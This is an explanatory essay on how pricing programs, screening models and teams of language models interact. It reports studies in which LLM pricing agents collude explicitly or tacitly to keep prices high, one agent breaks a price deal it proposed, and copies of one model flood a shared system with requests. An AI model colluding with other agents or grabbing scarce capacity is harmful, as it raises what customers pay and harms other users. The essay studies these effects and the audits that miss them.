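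A ring of cars is a feedback loop, so the product of all the cars' gains determines whether a disturbance grows. Suppose each of twenty human drivers has a gain of 1.1. Together they multiply a disturbance by about 6.7 per lap, so it shrinks only if the controlled car's gain is below about 0.15. With forty drivers, the limit is about 0.02. One car can therefore damp the waves from only a limited number of others, and on a long road the waves can build up again behind it.

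The ring also differed from a motorway in that nobody could change lanes and each run lasted no more than ten minutes. Ji, Gloudemans and colleagues (2026), in *Emission reduction potential of freeway stop-and-go wave smoothing*, point out that cars in ring experiments drove at less than 30 mph and met about ten times as many waves per mile as cars on real roads. On a motorway, absorbing a wave can require a gap of up to 0.2 miles, and other drivers tend to move into a gap that large.

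In November 2022 a consortium of universities and car makers tried the idea on Interstate 24 near Nashville, with 100 specially equipped cars in the morning rush hour. *Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes how a central computer combined reports from these cars with commercial traffic data about three minutes old and sent each car a suggested speed. On 97 of the cars, a program trained in simulation then adjusted the speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control. Cameras along four miles of the road tracked all the traffic.

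The special cars did not remove all the waves, and the team had not expected them to with so few on the road. The controllers were on for 38 per cent of the time on one day and 78 per cent on the next, when drivers were more comfortable with them and the data link was more reliable. Lee and colleagues describe one wave that shrank as two cars with active controllers passed through it, then grew as four cars with inactive controllers passed through. They also noticed that a large patch of high fuel use on the first day coincided with a cluster of cars whose controllers were inactive. The second day had no such clusters and no patch as large. Both observations fit the theory, but the traffic could have differed between places and days for other reasons.

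*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (2023) reports that, in the same test, one controlled Toyota in rush-hour traffic cut the variance of speeds among the cars up to 600 metres behind it by around 50 per cent. That is a reduction of about 29 per cent in standard deviation, the measure used in the table above.

On Vanderbilt University's project web page, *CIRCLES*, the organisers write that the test demonstrated that automated cars can smooth waves when they make up about 5 per cent of traffic. Lee and colleagues wrote only that the cars may have improved fuel efficiency. Simulations support the stronger claim. In *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lichtlé, Jang and colleagues (2024) replayed recorded I-24 journeys in simulation. Controlling 4 per cent of the cars saved more than 15 per cent of fuel in traffic with many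 waves, but it also reduced the number of cars the road carried. The smoothing was weaker when simulated drivers could change lanes.

Ji and colleagues say that another team in the project reported a 12 to 16 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions in the real test, but their own calculations suggest that this may be too high for ordinary rush-hour traffic. They used nine weeks of I-24 data to work out how much cars would save if each drove as smoothly as possible without falling more than 0.1 miles behind its actual position. Passenger cars would have saved 10 to 14 per cent on average, depending on the lane. A hundred cars, with their controllers off for much of the time, probably didn't save as much as smoothing every car's journey would.

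## Pricing programs that behave differently when they meet each other

In April 2011 Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book, for more than a million dollars each. Used copies started at $35.54. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes watching the two prices climb and working out the rules that set them.

Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook. A few hours later bordeebook set its own at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. The two programs formed a feedback loop with a gain per round of:

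0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684

At that rate a price doubles about every three days. When Eisen's laboratory first noticed the listing, bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95. Ten rounds multiplied that by about 10.8, to a peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. The loop still continued for a while, and Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found the price back up at $237.19 on 23 April. A climb from $134.97 to the peak would take 51 rounds, so the two programs may well have run for weeks before anyone looked.

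Each rule makes sense against a competitor whose price doesn't change. If the competitor charges $100, profnath charges $99.83 and has the cheapest copy. Bordeebook charges $127.06. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not own a copy. It could rely on its better customer ratings to attract an order, then buy the other seller's copy and keep the difference. Two copies of profnath's program would have slowly lowered the price, halving it in about 200 rounds. With profnath as the rival, any markup above 0.17 per cent was enough to make the price rise.

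Testing each program alone could still have caught one fault, which was that neither had an upper limit on its price. A tester could have found this by entering a rival price of a million dollars.

### Petrol stations in Germany

The booksellers gained nothing from their spiral, but sellers in other markets may profit when their pricing programs meet. Since 2013, German petrol stations have had to report every price change to a public authority in real time, and in 2017 pricing software that learns from data became widely available to them. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used the price records to study how the software affected stations' margins, the gap between retail and wholesale prices.

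No public list showed which stations had bought the software, so the researchers looked for weeks in which a station's pricing changed abruptly. Two of them, Clark and Ershov, describe the method in a 2023 article also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*. The researchers used four measures: how often a station changed its price each day, how quickly it reacted to rivals, how strongly it responded to crude oil prices, and how strongly it responded to local weather. They counted a station as an adopter if its sharpest changes in at least two of these measures came within four weeks of each other. About 20 per cent of stations met this test, most of them in the summer of 2017.

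A station that buys new software may also have a better manager or a changing neighbourhood, so comparing adopters with other stations would not isolate the software's effect. The researchers therefore used an *instrument*, something that makes a station more likely to adopt but should not affect its margins in any other way. Their instrument was the adoption decision of the brand's headquarters, which may help its stations pay for new technology. They could not observe that decision either, so they estimated it from the share of the brand's stations that seemed to have adopted.

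By this method, adoption raised margins by roughly 15 per cent, and the effect was much stronger where a station had competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and were then almost 40 per cent higher than in markets where none had. The main pattern was the same in the working papers, but the numbers differed. In August 2020 Assad and her co-authors reported that adoption raised margins by 9 per cent overall, and by 28 per cent in two-station markets where both had adopted. In January 2021 they put the two-station figure at 38 per cent, using three signs of adoption instead of four and counting about 30 per cent of stations as adopters.

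The 2021 version also found no change in margins in two-station markets where only one station had adopted the software. A petrol company that tried it against a rival who set prices by hand would therefore have seen no sign of a problem. Even where both stations adopted it, margins began to rise only after about a year.

By then the stations had become more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, though no more likely to match an increase. If each station knows that the other will follow within minutes, a price cut wins few customers and lowers the margin on every litre, so neither has much reason to make one. In a test of one station, the same quick matching would look like strong competition.

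The main weakness of the study is that it infers adoption from prices. A new manager or pricing policy could also change how often a station adjusts its prices and how fast it reacts to rivals. The timing of the changes makes software the more likely explanation, but the share of adopters fell from 30 to 20 per cent when the signs used to identify them changed, so at least one set of signs misclassified many stations. The instrument has a related problem because it is built from the same inferred adoptions. If a brand changed its pricing policy in 2017 for some other reason, many of its stations would look like adopters at once. The 2021 paper partly addresses this with a second instrument, the quality of local broadband, which gave similar but somewhat larger effects. Any explanation based on a policy change would also have to account for why margins rose only where every station in a small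 market had changed.

Even if the researchers identified the adopters correctly, their data do not show which product each station bought. Harrington (2024) writes that software from a2i Systems was widely adopted in Germany. Two rival stations may therefore have used the same program, which could have coordinated their prices using data from both. For this reason, Clark and Ershov want competition authorities to take a census of the software. Higher margins do not prove collusion, because simple programs that react to rivals' prices can raise prices even in a competitive equilibrium, as Brown and MacKay (2023) show in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*.

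### Language models told to make a profit

Experiments avoid these problems because the researchers know which program sets each price. Most use a version of the *Bertrand game*, in which sellers set prices simultaneously in each round and customers favour lower prices. The competitive price is the one at which no seller could earn more in a single round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price is the one that maximises the sellers' combined profit.

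Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two language models play as rival sellers. The models were instructed to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperation or price wars. They could not exchange messages and did not know that their competitor was a program. They soon settled on prices well above the competitive level, and a 2026 revision of the paper reports the same result with a newer model, GPT-5.2.

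Small changes in the wording of the agents' instructions affected prices. One version repeated that the agent should focus on long-term profit, and another mentioned that a lower price would sell more units. Both led to high prices, but prices were higher under the first, with profits close to a monopolist's. Agents with the first version also wrote more about avoiding price wars. To test whether such reasoning affected prices, Fish and colleagues returned the game to an earlier point and replaced an agent's notes with notes from another session that advised against a price war. The agent then set substantially higher prices.

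In August 2026, Anthropic ran a Bertrand game with three to eight agents that had the same wholesale costs and were each trying to maximise their own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they soon colluded. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings. Anthropic also counts this as collusion, but matching prices are weaker evidence than an explicit agreement, because sellers of identical goods would also end up charging the same price if they competed fiercely.

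These agents followed their instructions, and their high prices were not errors, since a shop owner who wants profit would want to avoid a price war. The sellers' combined behavior is what harms customers. An auditor who compared each agent's conduct with its instructions would find nothing to correct unless the instructions also ruled out collusion. Competition law has a similar gap. Clark and Ershov note that authorities have concentrated on explicit communication between competitors, so in most jurisdictions a company does not break the law just by adopting a pricing program on its own.

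### When collusion fails

Collusion among these agents can also be fragile. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) first tested their agents, which ran on the model DeepSeek-R1, on standard one-round problems, and the agents set prices within 5 per cent of the textbook answers. In the repeated game, two agents told to maximise long-run profit raised prices 22 per cent above the competitive level, while two that pursued only immediate profit kept prices at about that level. A mixed pair raised them by 10 per cent. When one agent had less access to its competitor's past prices, the increase was 7 per cent.

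Prices moved closer to the competitive level as more sellers joined, from 36 per cent above it with three patient agents to 11 per cent with four and 3 per cent with five. Economists would expect collusion to weaken in larger groups, because each member gets a smaller share of the joint profit and has more to gain by undercutting the rest. Pairing a language model with an older kind of program, which learns by trial and error what each price earns, also kept prices within 2 to 8 per cent of the competitive level. But when a larger language model was paired with a smaller one, the larger one led, the smaller one followed, and prices rose by 21 per cent.

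Agents sometimes break their agreements. The company Andon Labs has language models run competing vending machines in a simulation. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol emailed its competitors to propose a minimum price and soon sold below it (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026).

### Markets that mix different models

The risk of collusion also depends on which models meet. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) set up markets of four sellers, each run by the cheapest model from one of four providers. Every market lasted 200 rounds. Each unit cost 1.00 to supply, the competitive price was 1.33 and the monopoly price was 2.05. In the table below, a profit index of 0 means that sellers earned the competitive profit, and 1 means the monopoly profit. The figures are averages over the last 50 rounds of 20 runs.

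| Sellers | Profit index | Average price | Runs that settled (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

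The market with one seller of each model was close to competitive, while Gemini and Claude earned more in a market together than either did with copies of itself. In Lee's seven comparisons of mixed markets with the corresponding single-model markets, no difference was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. The evidence is much stronger for differences between the single-model markets, where four Claude or four Gemini sellers clearly colluded more than four DeepSeek or four GPT sellers.

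Some of the high prices were mistakes that cost the sellers money. Before it had seen any other seller's price, Gemini charged exactly 3.00 in every run, and four of the 20 all-Gemini markets settled at that price. By Lee's demand formula, about 93 per cent of customers buy nothing when all four sellers charge 3.00, and each seller earns less than half the competitive profit. A seller that cut its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about fourteen times as much in that round. The agents nevertheless described their situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had reason to leave.

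An opening price of 3.00 is hardly a fault in one seller that knows nothing yet about demand. It does damage when all four sellers open there, because each then sees three competitors charging the same price, which seems to confirm its choice. Pairing Gemini with a different model usually corrected the mistake. Prices ended far above the monopoly level in only one of the 20 markets that paired Gemini with Claude, which always opened at 2.50, and in none of the markets that paired Gemini with DeepSeek.

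The all-GPT markets went wrong in another way. GPT's written plans contained a rule to stay close to competitors' prices but no calculation of profit. With four such sellers, the market followed whichever one had last changed its price, and nothing pulled the shared price back towards a profitable level. In 14 of the 20 runs the price drifted up to between 2.8 and 3.2, and in two it fell below cost.

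Testing a program with copies of itself can also overstate how high prices will be when it meets other programs. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues paired seven standard learning programs in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. One of them, UCB, gives extra weight to prices it has seldom tried. The price ended near the competitive level when UCB met five of the other programs and somewhat above it when it met the sixth, but stayed close to the highest allowed when it met a copy of itself.

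The same researchers found that a language model's prices depend on how a company connects it to the market. Agents that chose a new price every round, after reading the full record of recent prices including their competitor's, could keep prices high when they met copies of themselves. Other agents received only a summary of past results and, every 25 rounds, set the probability of charging each possible price. When these agents met copies of themselves, their prices moved towards the competitive level. Bichler and colleagues conclude that an audit of a pricing agent has to cover how it is connected to the market, as well as the model and its instructions.

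## One screening model used by many employers

The pricing programs in the last section raised prices by reacting to one another. Errors can also add up across agents that never interact but share a flaw.

Suppose ten employers screen job applicants with software, and each employer's program wrongly rejects 10 per cent of good applicants. If the programs' errors are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good applicant is 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. If all the employers use the same program, the chance is one in ten. Researchers call this reliance on one program a *monoculture*, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which one disease can wipe out.

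Each employer's audit would find a 10 per cent error rate whether the ten employers made independent errors or shared one program, and comparing the ten rates would reveal nothing more. The two cases differ in how the wrong rejections are spread among applicants. With independent errors, about 65 per cent of good applicants are wrongly rejected at least once, but practically all of them pass at another employer. With a shared program, 90 per cent of good applicants are never wrongly rejected, and 10 per cent are rejected by all ten employers.

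Different programs can produce a milder version of the same problem. Suppose 2 per cent of good applicants have an unusual CV, and each program rejects 80 per cent of them and about 8.6 per cent of the other good applicants. Every program still has an overall error rate of 10 per cent, but all ten now reject about one good applicant in 470. The correlation between any two programs' errors is only 0.11, but it has a large effect across the group, as it did with the appraisers who read the same market report.

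### When a more accurate program makes hiring worse

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that employers can hire worse staff when they share a screening program, even when the program is more accurate than the recruiters it replaces. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool, choosing in random order and taking the highest remaining candidate on their ranking. Each firm can use its own recruiter's ranking or one from an algorithm that its competitor can also use. The two recruiters make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking.

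Suppose three candidates would be worth 100,000, 50,000 and 0 euros a year to either firm. In the Mallows model, one of the standard ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, each pair of candidates in the wrong order divides a ranking's probability by a fixed factor. In this example, the factor is 2 for the recruiters and 2.2 for the algorithm. The algorithm then ranks the best candidate first 60 per cent of the time, and a recruiter 57 per cent. The table shows the average value of the person a firm hires, in thousands of euros.

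| | Competitor uses its recruiter | Competitor uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiter | 62.1 | 61.4 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 64.1 | 61.9 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its competitor does, so both adopt it, and each gets 61.9 instead of the 62.1 it would have got if both had kept their recruiters. The algorithm ranks the best candidate last 12.4 per cent of the time, and then neither firm hires that person. A single recruiter makes this mistake more often, 14.3 per cent of the time, but the other recruiter may correct it, so the two together miss the best candidate only 11.6 per cent of the time.

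Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, for two firms under the Mallows model of ranking, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the firms' recruiters but makes hiring worse overall when both firms use it. This holds for any candidate values and any level of recruiter accuracy. A much more accurate algorithm would still improve hiring. The losses in their examples are mostly small, about 4 per cent in one and 0.2 per cent in another with three firms. In a different standard model of ranking, sharing an algorithm makes no difference. In one case with fifteen candidates, they found that the second firm to hire did better with its competitor's algorithm than with an equally accurate independent recruiter.

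In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) studied a more general model, with any number of firms and sources of advice. They showed that when each firm chooses the best source for itself, the total value of the people hired is at least half of what the best possible arrangement would give. The proof assumes that no candidate has a negative value and that every source is more likely to put two candidates in the right order than in the wrong one. If sources can violate the second condition without restriction, the loss has no limit.

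### People whom every system fails

Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, introduced the term *outcome homogenisation* for the tendency of the same people to get a bad result from every decision-maker. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the systems' errors were independent. In the ten-employer example, the ratio is 1 if the employers use independent programs and a billion if they all use the same one.

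They tested whether shared training data raises this ratio, using German credit records and American census records. For the census data, one model predicted whether a person had a job, another their income relative to the poverty line, and a third whether they had health insurance. The three models learned either from records of the same people or each from a different random group. Error rates were almost identical in the two setups, but in most comparisons the models with shared data more often failed the same people.

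The effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals. An auditor who compared only each group's average results could therefore miss people whom every model fails.

Sharing a model sometimes made programs less likely to fail on the same people, contrary to what the researchers expected. When they built programs to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities, programs trained from scratch on those photographs failed on the same people more often than programs that started from one shared, broadly trained model. The researchers suspect that the broader training kept the programs from picking up quirks of the celebrity photographs.

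Commercial systems also tend to fail on the same cases. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) examined eleven datasets, each processed by three commercial systems. In all eleven, the share of cases that all three systems got wrong was higher than it would be if their errors were independent. The table shows four of the datasets, with the expected share calculated by multiplying the three error rates.

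| Task (dataset) | Error rates of the three systems | All three wrong, expected | All three wrong, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising spoken digits (DIGIT) | 21.7%, 25.9%, 47.2% | 2.7% | 12.9% |
| Reading emotions from faces (FER+) | 15.6%, 31.6%, 32.3% | 1.6% | 6.6% |
| Judging the tone of a text (WAIMAI) | 11.0%, 15.1%, 18.1% | 0.3% | 6.5% |
| Judging the tone of a text (SHOP) | 7.8%, 9.5%, 12.2% | 0.1% | 3.9% |

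Improving one system did little for people whom all three had failed. Between 2020 and 2021, Amazon's system cut its error rate on WAIMAI by 2.5 percentage points. It corrected its errors on 78 texts that all three systems had got wrong, but made new errors on 78 others that its two competitors also got wrong. Across all the improvements Toups and colleagues studied, cases that both other systems got wrong made up 27 per cent of the errors available to fix, but only about 10 per cent of those that developers fixed.

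Some recordings and photographs are harder than others, so the systems' failures are unlikely to be fully independent. In the emotion dataset, all three systems were more likely to fail on faces that human labellers disagreed about, but they also failed on some that the labellers found clear. Toups and colleagues calculated that difficulty alone could explain their results only if about a quarter of all cases were roughly 3.5 times as hard as average. They also point out that someone failed by every system suffers the same harm whatever the cause.

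People make correlated errors too. Relative to what independent errors would produce, two dermatologists got the same cases wrong more often than two diagnostic programs did on 656 photographs of skin lesions. But the programs' shared failures were concentrated among patients with dark skin. The programs failed together 8.2 percentage points more often than expected for the darkest skin tones, and 1.5 points less often for the lightest. The dermatologists showed no significant difference by skin tone.

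### How similar different language models are

Choosing a language model from a different developer may not protect an employer from a monoculture, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had guessed among the wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

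Models made more similar mistakes when they came from the same company or had the same basic design. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when their developers and designs differed. A Google model and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions both got wrong.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even two models with nothing in common would agree on wrong answers more often than if they guessed at random. Accurate models may agree more often partly because the questions they still get wrong tend to have one especially tempting wrong answer. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike.

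Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that corrects for accuracy:

*κ* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*)

Chance agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracy would give the same answer if they spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. Two models that each answer 80 per cent of four-option questions correctly would agree on about 65 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, *κ* is about 0.42. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to each option.

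Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models by accuracy and compared each with similarly accurate models from other developers. More accurate models were more similar to each other, as measured by *κ*. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably does not explain the trend.

These similarities can also distort an isolated audit if the auditor uses one language model to grade another. In one of Goel and colleagues' tests, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, graded with an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51 per cent. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that the people running a system may treat agreement between similar models as confirmation when the models have made the same mistake.

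Forecasts show a similar pattern. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no questions about events. These figures probably overstate how much the models have in common, because a surprising event gives every forecaster an error in the same direction, and the models may have seen some of the answers in their training data.

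### Applicants whom nearly every model rejects

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring with real CVs. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If twenty firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interview. When firms used a varied selection of language models, about 20 per cent got none. With one shared model, 75 per cent would get none, because every firm would interview the same people.

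In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) studied how training affects such agreement. They asked ten models from ten developers to choose between two applicants for jobs in 76 occupations. They changed one applicant's name and graduation year to suggest a different race, sex or age, and ran each comparison 20 times. They counted that applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other one in more than half of the runs. If each model had been equally likely to favour either applicant, independently of the other models, about 1 per cent of these applicants would have been excluded.

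The researchers tested each model as a *base model*, which has only learned to predict text, and again after *post-training*, which teaches it to follow instructions and give better answers. Post-training raised the share of excluded applicants from 5.6 to 17.3 per cent. Most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which is what employers want. Many of the excluded applicants may have been the weaker of the two candidates.

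Bias against older applicants accounts for a smaller part of the exclusion. Tested individually, the post-trained models put older applicants at a disadvantage of 1.2 to 12.7 percentage points. Across all ten models, 20.1 per cent of applicants aged 45 or over were excluded, compared with 14.5 per cent of those aged 35 or under. An audit of a single model could therefore have detected the age bias, but not how many people nearly all the models would reject. All ten were open models small enough to run on a single chip, so larger commercial models may behave differently.

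### The case for sharing a model

Raghavan, who co-wrote the 2021 paper on shared algorithms, has since defended these algorithms against some of their critics. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) point out that if employers have a fixed number of jobs to fill, the same number of people will go without one whether or not the employers share a program. With a shared program, an applicant whom the first firm narrowly rejects will be near the top of the next firm's list, because the person the first firm hired is no longer available. A shared program shuts out more people only if employers leave jobs empty when applicants fall below a fixed score.

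Using different programs can also leave a good applicant without a job. If each firm hires one person and each program has a different favourite, an applicant whom every program ranks second is not hired. Whether a shared program is more likely to exclude a whole social group depends on the programs available. Sharing guarantees that a group is shut out if each available program ranks some group last, and that no group is shut out if none of them does.

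This argument works best for hiring, where one applicant's success usually means another's failure. It does not apply to the speech and skin-lesion programs that Toups and colleagues studied. A program can recognise one more person's voice without taking anything away from anyone else, so when every system fails the same person, that loss is avoidable.

Kim and colleagues simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 jobs, and found that sharing a model had benefits as well as costs. Applicants who got jobs were more likely to get one they preferred, because several firms wanted them and they could choose. Applicants also gained less from sending more applications. Sending 30 instead of one roughly doubled an applicant's chance of getting a job when all the firms used the same model, but multiplied it by about seven when firms chose at random. Hedden and Raghavan note that people who can send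 more applications tend to be wealthier.

When all the firms in the simulation used the same language model, they were least likely to be matched with the applicants human raters had scored highest. They did best when they used the newest model from each of several AI companies. These models' errors were more alike than those of a random selection of models, but their greater accuracy made up for it.

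A shared program may also be easier to correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to detect when one ranking determines who gets hired. Once the developer fixes the fault, every employer benefits. By contrast, improving one of the three systems in Toups and colleagues' study rarely helped the people whom all three had failed. A shared program also evaluates the same CV the same way everywhere, so an applicant's chances depend less on which recruiter reads it. But the variety among human recruiters protects some applicants. Bommasani and colleagues cite a study in which 21 per cent of firms accounted for 46 per cent of the racial bias in interview decisions, so applicants could find fairer treatment at other firms.

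Employers might get some of the advantages of both shared and separate programs by combining several programs into one that they all use. Hedden and Raghavan think this could match or beat separate programs, but they are unsure whether it is practical.

### Copies of a model competing for the same resource

Shared models can also cause trouble when agents choose their own actions. In the August 2026 experiments that included the pricing game, Anthropic asked 30 agents running on the same model to build a computer game together. Eighteen of them created a branch, a separate line of work in the shared code, with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic told another group to build something impressive, more than half chose one of two kinds of program, although they could have discussed their plans. In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The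 Cartographer's Last Commission".

None of these choices would look like an error in a test of one agent. Similar choices do more harm when agents compete for something scarce. In another experiment, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They set up programs that contacted the system 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests but accepted only 117 jobs.

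Anthropic did not report a comparison with a mixture of models, so it is unclear how much of this flood of requests came from the agents' similarity. Agents running on different models might also have sent requests as fast as they could, since each had a reason to get ahead of the others. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more than those in its experiments, because they will have different information and not all run on its models. It still expects them to behave much more alike than people would. A shared forum where agents agree on rules might help, though Anthropic writes that this would depend on their instructions and on how readily the model cooperates.

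Rewarding agents for making different choices may not make their choices more varied. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) cites experiments by Ballestero, Hosseini and co-workers in which human players varied their choices more when rewarded for differing, but language models remained as similar as before. In the paper's own simulated freight market, the models' choices were also extremely similar on the first day. Prices, capacity and ratings in this market changed in response to the agents' actions, and how long the similarity lasted depended on the market's rules.

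## Teams of language models that judge credit applicants

The screening programs in the last section judged applicants without access to one another's verdicts. Language models can also work as a team, discussing an applicant until they agree. A lender that has checked each model for bias might expect the team to be at least as fair as its members, since any of them can object to a biased judgement.

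### Auditing one model

A fairness audit compares a model's results for different groups of people. Suppose a model decides which loan applicants to approve, and an auditor runs it on the records of 100 men and 100 women who have already had loans. In each group, 80 people repaid their loans.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Repaid, model approves | 75 | 66 |
| Repaid, model rejects | 5 | 14 |
| Defaulted, model approves | 10 | 6 |
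| Defaulted, model rejects | 10 | 14 |

The model is right about 85 of the men and 80 of the women. One common fairness metric is the accuracy gap, the absolute difference between the two groups' accuracy:

|0.85 − 0.80| = 0.05, or 5 percentage points

Other metrics produce different gaps for the same decisions. Among people who repaid, the model approves 94 per cent of the men but only 82.5 per cent of the women, a gap of more than 11 points. Precision, the share of approved applicants who repaid, is 88 per cent for men and 92 per cent for women, a gap of about 3 points.

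### Fair parts and unfair wholes

*Fairness Under Composition* (Dwork and Ilvento, 2018) showed that programs that are fair on their own can form an unfair system. In one example, everyone in group B has medium qualifications and a 75 per cent chance of approval. Half of group A is highly qualified and always approved, while the other half is poorly qualified and has a 50 per cent chance. Group A's overall approval rate is therefore also 75 per cent, so a lender that decides this way passes an audit that compares the two groups' approval rates.

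Now let everyone apply to two such lenders, which decide independently. The chance of getting at least one loan is:

- group B: 1 − 0.25² = 93.75 per cent
- group A: ½ × 1 + ½ × (1 − 0.5²) = 87.5 per cent

A gap of more than 6 points appears even though neither lender treats the groups differently on average. With five lenders, the gap shrinks to about 1.5 points because nearly everyone gets a loan from at least one of them. If the lenders shared one program that always gave an applicant the same answer, a second application would change nothing and there would be no gap.

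Dwork and Ilvento treat this example as partly a technicality, because the second application brings individuals closer together, reducing the difference between a medium and a poorly qualified applicant from 25 points to about 19. Their main result uses a stricter standard, *individual fairness*, which requires that people who are similar for a given task have similar chances.

Suppose two women are equally qualified for a job, and one has just had a baby. An employer's program bids with probability 0.6 to show each woman a job advertisement. A seller of household goods bids for the new mother with probability 0.5 and for the other woman with probability 0.1, which is fair for its purposes because the mother is more likely to buy. The web page has room for one advertisement, and the seller outbids the employer whenever both bid. The new mother sees the job advertisement with probability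 (1 − 0.5) × 0.6, or 30 per cent, and the other woman sees it with probability (1 − 0.1) × 0.6, or 54 per cent.

Dwork and Ilvento proved that such combinations exist for any two tasks on which people differ, under any rule for settling competing bids. An employer who noticed that too few women saw the job ad might bid more for all women. That could equalise the rates at which men and women saw the ad even if the household seller still outbid the employer for mothers, and an audit by gender would not detect this.

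As a remedy, they also propose that the website first pick an advertiser at random, then run only that advertiser's program. If each advertiser is equally likely to be picked, both women see the job advertisement 30 per cent of the time, but the site shows fewer advertisements overall. Programs that look unfair on their own can also combine into a fair system, so neither passing nor failing an isolated audit establishes whether the whole system is fair.

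### Discussion among different models

Unlike the advertisers' programs, language models in a team read each other's reasons and may change their answers in response. *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that few researchers have studied how bias changes within such a team.

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues at Featurespace, a company owned by Visa, tested teams built from ten models by five developers in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems* (2025). Most teams combined three different models. Twelve teams predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and eight predicted whether each of 763 customers of a German bank was a high credit risk.

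The researchers used two discussion formats. In open discussion, agents read what the others had said and replied. In the drafting format, each agent first answered alone, then revised its answer after reading the others' drafts. Discussion ended when all agents agreed or after five rounds. The table shows the accuracy gap between men and women, in percentage points, for three of the teams on the income task.

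| Members, with each one's gap when working alone | Open discussion | Drafts first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (10.9), Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.8), Mistral Nemo (11.5) | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| GPT-4.1 (10.9), GPT-4.1 Mini (10.8), Gemini 2.5 Flash (9.5) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (10.9), Grok 4 (15.8), Claude Sonnet 4 (8.0) | 8.0 | 9.9 |

GPT-4.1 belongs to all three teams. One team has a larger gap than any of its members, but the increase is small. If half of the 488 people were women, about five changed verdicts would move the gap by two points.

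Madigan and colleagues compared each team's accuracy gap with that of each of its members. The median change was a fall of about 3 per cent on the income task and 8 per cent on the credit task. On the company's website, Madigan writes that most changes were small but that teams occasionally became more unfair "by a factor of ten".

The largest increase came from comparing a team with an unusually fair member. On the income task, Grok 4 alone had a precision gap of 2.3 points, while its team with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 had a gap of 25.6 points after open discussion, eleven times as large. But Claude Sonnet 4 alone had a gap of 27.7 points, so a company that replaced it with this team would see the gap fall slightly.

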